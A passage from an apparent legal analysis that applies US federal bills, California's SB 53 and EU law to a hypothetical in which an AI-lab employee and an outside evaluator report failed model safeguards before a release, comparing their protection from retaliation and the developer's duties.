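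The remedies would help Owen less than Ruth. Back pay replaces lost wages from an employer, and the developer never paid him any. He could seek damages for the job he lost. But if the nonprofit had kept him on and he had lost only his access to the model, he might have almost no financial loss to claim. The fine does not depend on the victim's loss, so it would be the main deterrent against punishing evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay.

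### The Great American AI Act draft

Section 113 of the June 2026 discussion draft also protects employees. This comparison omits the later FRONTIER Act because its official summary includes no such protection.

Section 113 defines an employer much as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does, so Owen again has no claim against the developer. Ruth may have one, but the draft's definition of an AI violation covers only breaches of federal law. She could rely on the draft's cross-reference to the law for federal employees, which protects reports of substantial and specific dangers. The developer would cite the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, which describes the section as protecting reports of "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers.

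Ruth could also argue that the company had broken the safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives draft. The draft defines a critical safety incident to include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have to report such incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. The safeguards here failed in three of 20 attempts. If a failure during a test counts as an incident, the company would break federal law by missing the deadline, and Ruth could report that.

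The company would object that testing is meant to find failures and that reporting every one would overwhelm the center. The objection is reasonable, and the sponsors left this category out of the FRONTIER Act. Section 113 has the same recipients and remedies as the introduced whistleblower bill, and the company would again have no duty to answer Ruth.

### California's SB 53

Neither Ruth nor Owen would have clear statutory protection in California before the release. Ruth's work doesn't involve critical safety incidents, so even a court that read the law broadly would be unlikely to consider her a covered employee. A colleague on the safety team who sent the same letter could have a claim if she had reasonable cause to believe that a single attack on a water system could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

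Ruth would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects all employees but only when they report violations. The company may well violate SB 53 on the day of the release if it publishes a report that leaves out the result, but planning to leave it out may not count as a violation. Ruth would therefore be safer writing to the attorney general the day after the release, when the public would already be using the model.

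Even then, the company could claim that it did not carry out this test under its own safety framework, and SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments that are carried out under that framework. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. This company would have left the result out without saying so.

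Ruth might not be able to use the internal channel that SB 53 requires for covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely use it to report violations of law, but is unsure whether companies will give them access. Ruth's warning is about a danger, so the company would not have to answer it. If it fired her, she would have no claim under SB 53 and would probably need to persuade a court that the dismissal violated public policy.

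Owen has no claim against the developer under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI points out that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation even for taking part in a government investigation. After the release, section 1102.5 could protect Owen from the nonprofit, because the section's wording is not limited to violations by the worker's own employer.

Even a protected report might not delay the release. The Institute finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour.

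### European Union law

EU law would not normally protect Ruth and Owen while they work in California under American contracts. Suppose instead that they do the same jobs under European contracts, in a country whose law provides only the protections the Whistleblower Directive requires, and that they write to the European AI Office.

The Directive would cover Ruth because it protects staff in any role. It would very probably cover Owen too, because he learned of the result through his work with the developer. It is less certain that it would cover the subject of their report, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But they could report the planned release as a likely breach of the duty to reduce systemic risks, since the company has not shown that its new filter works. They would therefore probably be protected, though how these rules apply to an unreleased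 model is unsettled.

If Ruth and Owen used the developer's internal channel, the company would have to reply, but its explanation could arrive more than two months after the release. They could avoid this delay by going straight to the AI Office.

The developer would have to justify Ruth's dismissal in court, and ending the nonprofit's agreement because of Owen's report would also count as retaliation. National law would determine the compensation and penalties.

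By signing the Code of Practice, the developer also promised not to retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through work for the signatory (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Owen fits this description. He could not sue if the developer broke this promise, but the developer would have a practical reason to keep the nonprofit. The Code expects independent outside testing of each new frontier model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", so the developer would probably need to find another evaluator before the release if it dropped the nonprofit.

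### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows whether the *developer* would be liable for retaliating against Ruth or Owen. The answers marked "probably", "possibly" or "uncertain" depend on unsettled questions of interpretation. Each change is applied separately to the original facts.

| Text | Original case | The company broke its own safety framework | They went to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
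| Federal bill as introduced | Ruth: probably. Owen: no | No change | Neither |
| Federal bill with the amendments | Ruth: yes. Owen: probably | No change | Both: possibly |
| Great American AI Act draft | Ruth: uncertain. Owen: no | Ruth: yes. Owen: no | Neither |
| California law | Neither | Ruth: yes. Owen: no | Neither |
| EU law | Both: probably | No change | Both: possibly |

**The company broke its own framework.** Suppose the published framework promises to repeat a failed test within a week of changing a safeguard, and ten days have passed without a new test. The company has violated SB 53. Ruth is still not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects her report to the attorney general.

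The Institute for Law & AI adds that any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 can use the worker-friendly burden of proof and ask for a temporary court order. The company would risk a penalty of up to $10,000 for the retaliation, on top of Ruth's other remedies, and up to $1 million for breaking its framework. If the framework had promised to repeat tests only "where appropriate", the company might not have broken it, and Ruth might again lack protection.

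The Great American AI Act draft would make complying with the framework a federal duty, so Ruth would no longer need either of her doubtful arguments. Under the whistleblower bill as introduced, breaking a framework is not by itself a violation of federal law, but it would help her show that the company had not responded appropriately. The amendments would cover breaches of state AI laws, which would give her and Owen a second subject to report. In the EU, the broken promise would be useful evidence that the company was not managing the risk properly.

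**They went to a journalist.** Suppose Ruth and Owen warn the manager and, when nothing happens, talk to a newspaper instead of the attorney general. The introduced bill, the Great American AI Act draft and California's laws do not protect what they tell the newspaper. The draft cross-references the federal employees' law, which can protect leaks to the press, but this would not help them because section 113 requires the disclosure to go to one of its listed recipients.

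Under the introduced bill, Ruth could still argue that her earlier warning to the manager contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the leak alone, which might not be hard to produce.

Under the amendments, much would depend on what counts as a "reasonable period" for the company to act. With the release three weeks away, a court might accept several days as reasonable. The exception for imminent and serious dangers is less certain to apply, because the model would not reach the public until the release.

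EU law is stricter because an unsuccessful warning to the company is not enough. Going to an authority first would normally mean waiting until after the release, so Ruth and Owen would have to show reasonable grounds to believe the release might be an imminent danger to the public interest. The Code's promise probably would not help them because, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, it covers information that goes to "competent authorities".

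**The reporter is on a work visa.** The answers in the table would stay the same, because these protections do not depend on citizenship. But Ruth might have to leave the country before she could benefit from hers. If she held an H-1B visa and complained to the Labor Department ten days after she was fired, the department's first finding would be due 70 days after the firing. She would usually have only 60 days from the firing to find a new sponsor or leave.

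The amendments could let Ruth stay and work during her case. Owen's visa would depend on the nonprofit, so he would have to show that it withdrew his sponsorship because of his report. The introduced bill does not mention visas. Ruth could argue that sponsorship is one of the "terms and conditions of employment" that an employer may not use to punish her, but winning that argument would not by itself extend her stay.

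SB 53 does not mention visas either, but the text on FindLaw provides for temporary court orders, which could help the colleague on the safety team if she were on a visa. If a judge ordered the company to take her back within the 60 days, she might be able to keep her status. The EU Directive treats dismissal as retaliation whatever the worker's nationality, but it does not extend anyone's residence permit.

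### What each text requires of the developer

Most of a developer's duties apply whether or not anyone like Ruth or Owen comes forward. In the table, "introduced" means a member of Congress has filed the text as a bill, and "proposed" means it is still a draft or a suggested amendment.

| Duty | Federal bill (introduced) | Bill with July 2026 amendments (proposed) | Great American AI Act draft (proposed) | SB 53 (enacted) | EU Directive and AI Act (enacted) |
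|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain from retaliation | Against employees and contractors | Also against outside testers with a written agreement | Against employees and contractors | Against covered employees | Against workers and many outsiders |
| Remove restrictive contract terms | No, but they cannot waive the bill's rights | Yes | No, but they cannot waive the draft's rights | Yes, if they prevent covered employees' protected reports | No general duty, but they cannot block protected reports |
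| Notify staff | No | No | No | Covered employees | Workers, about how to report to authorities |
| Run an anonymous channel | No | No | No | Large developers | Companies with 50 workers need a channel; anonymity depends on the country |
| Answer reports | No | No | No | Large developers, every month | Within three months of confirming receipt |
| Inform directors | No | No | No | Large developers, every quarter | No |
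| Pay damages or fines for retaliation | Double back pay and damages | Also fines of up to 1% of revenue | Double back pay and damages | Legal fees and probably damages; existing state penalty of up to $10,000 | Full compensation, plus penalties under national law |
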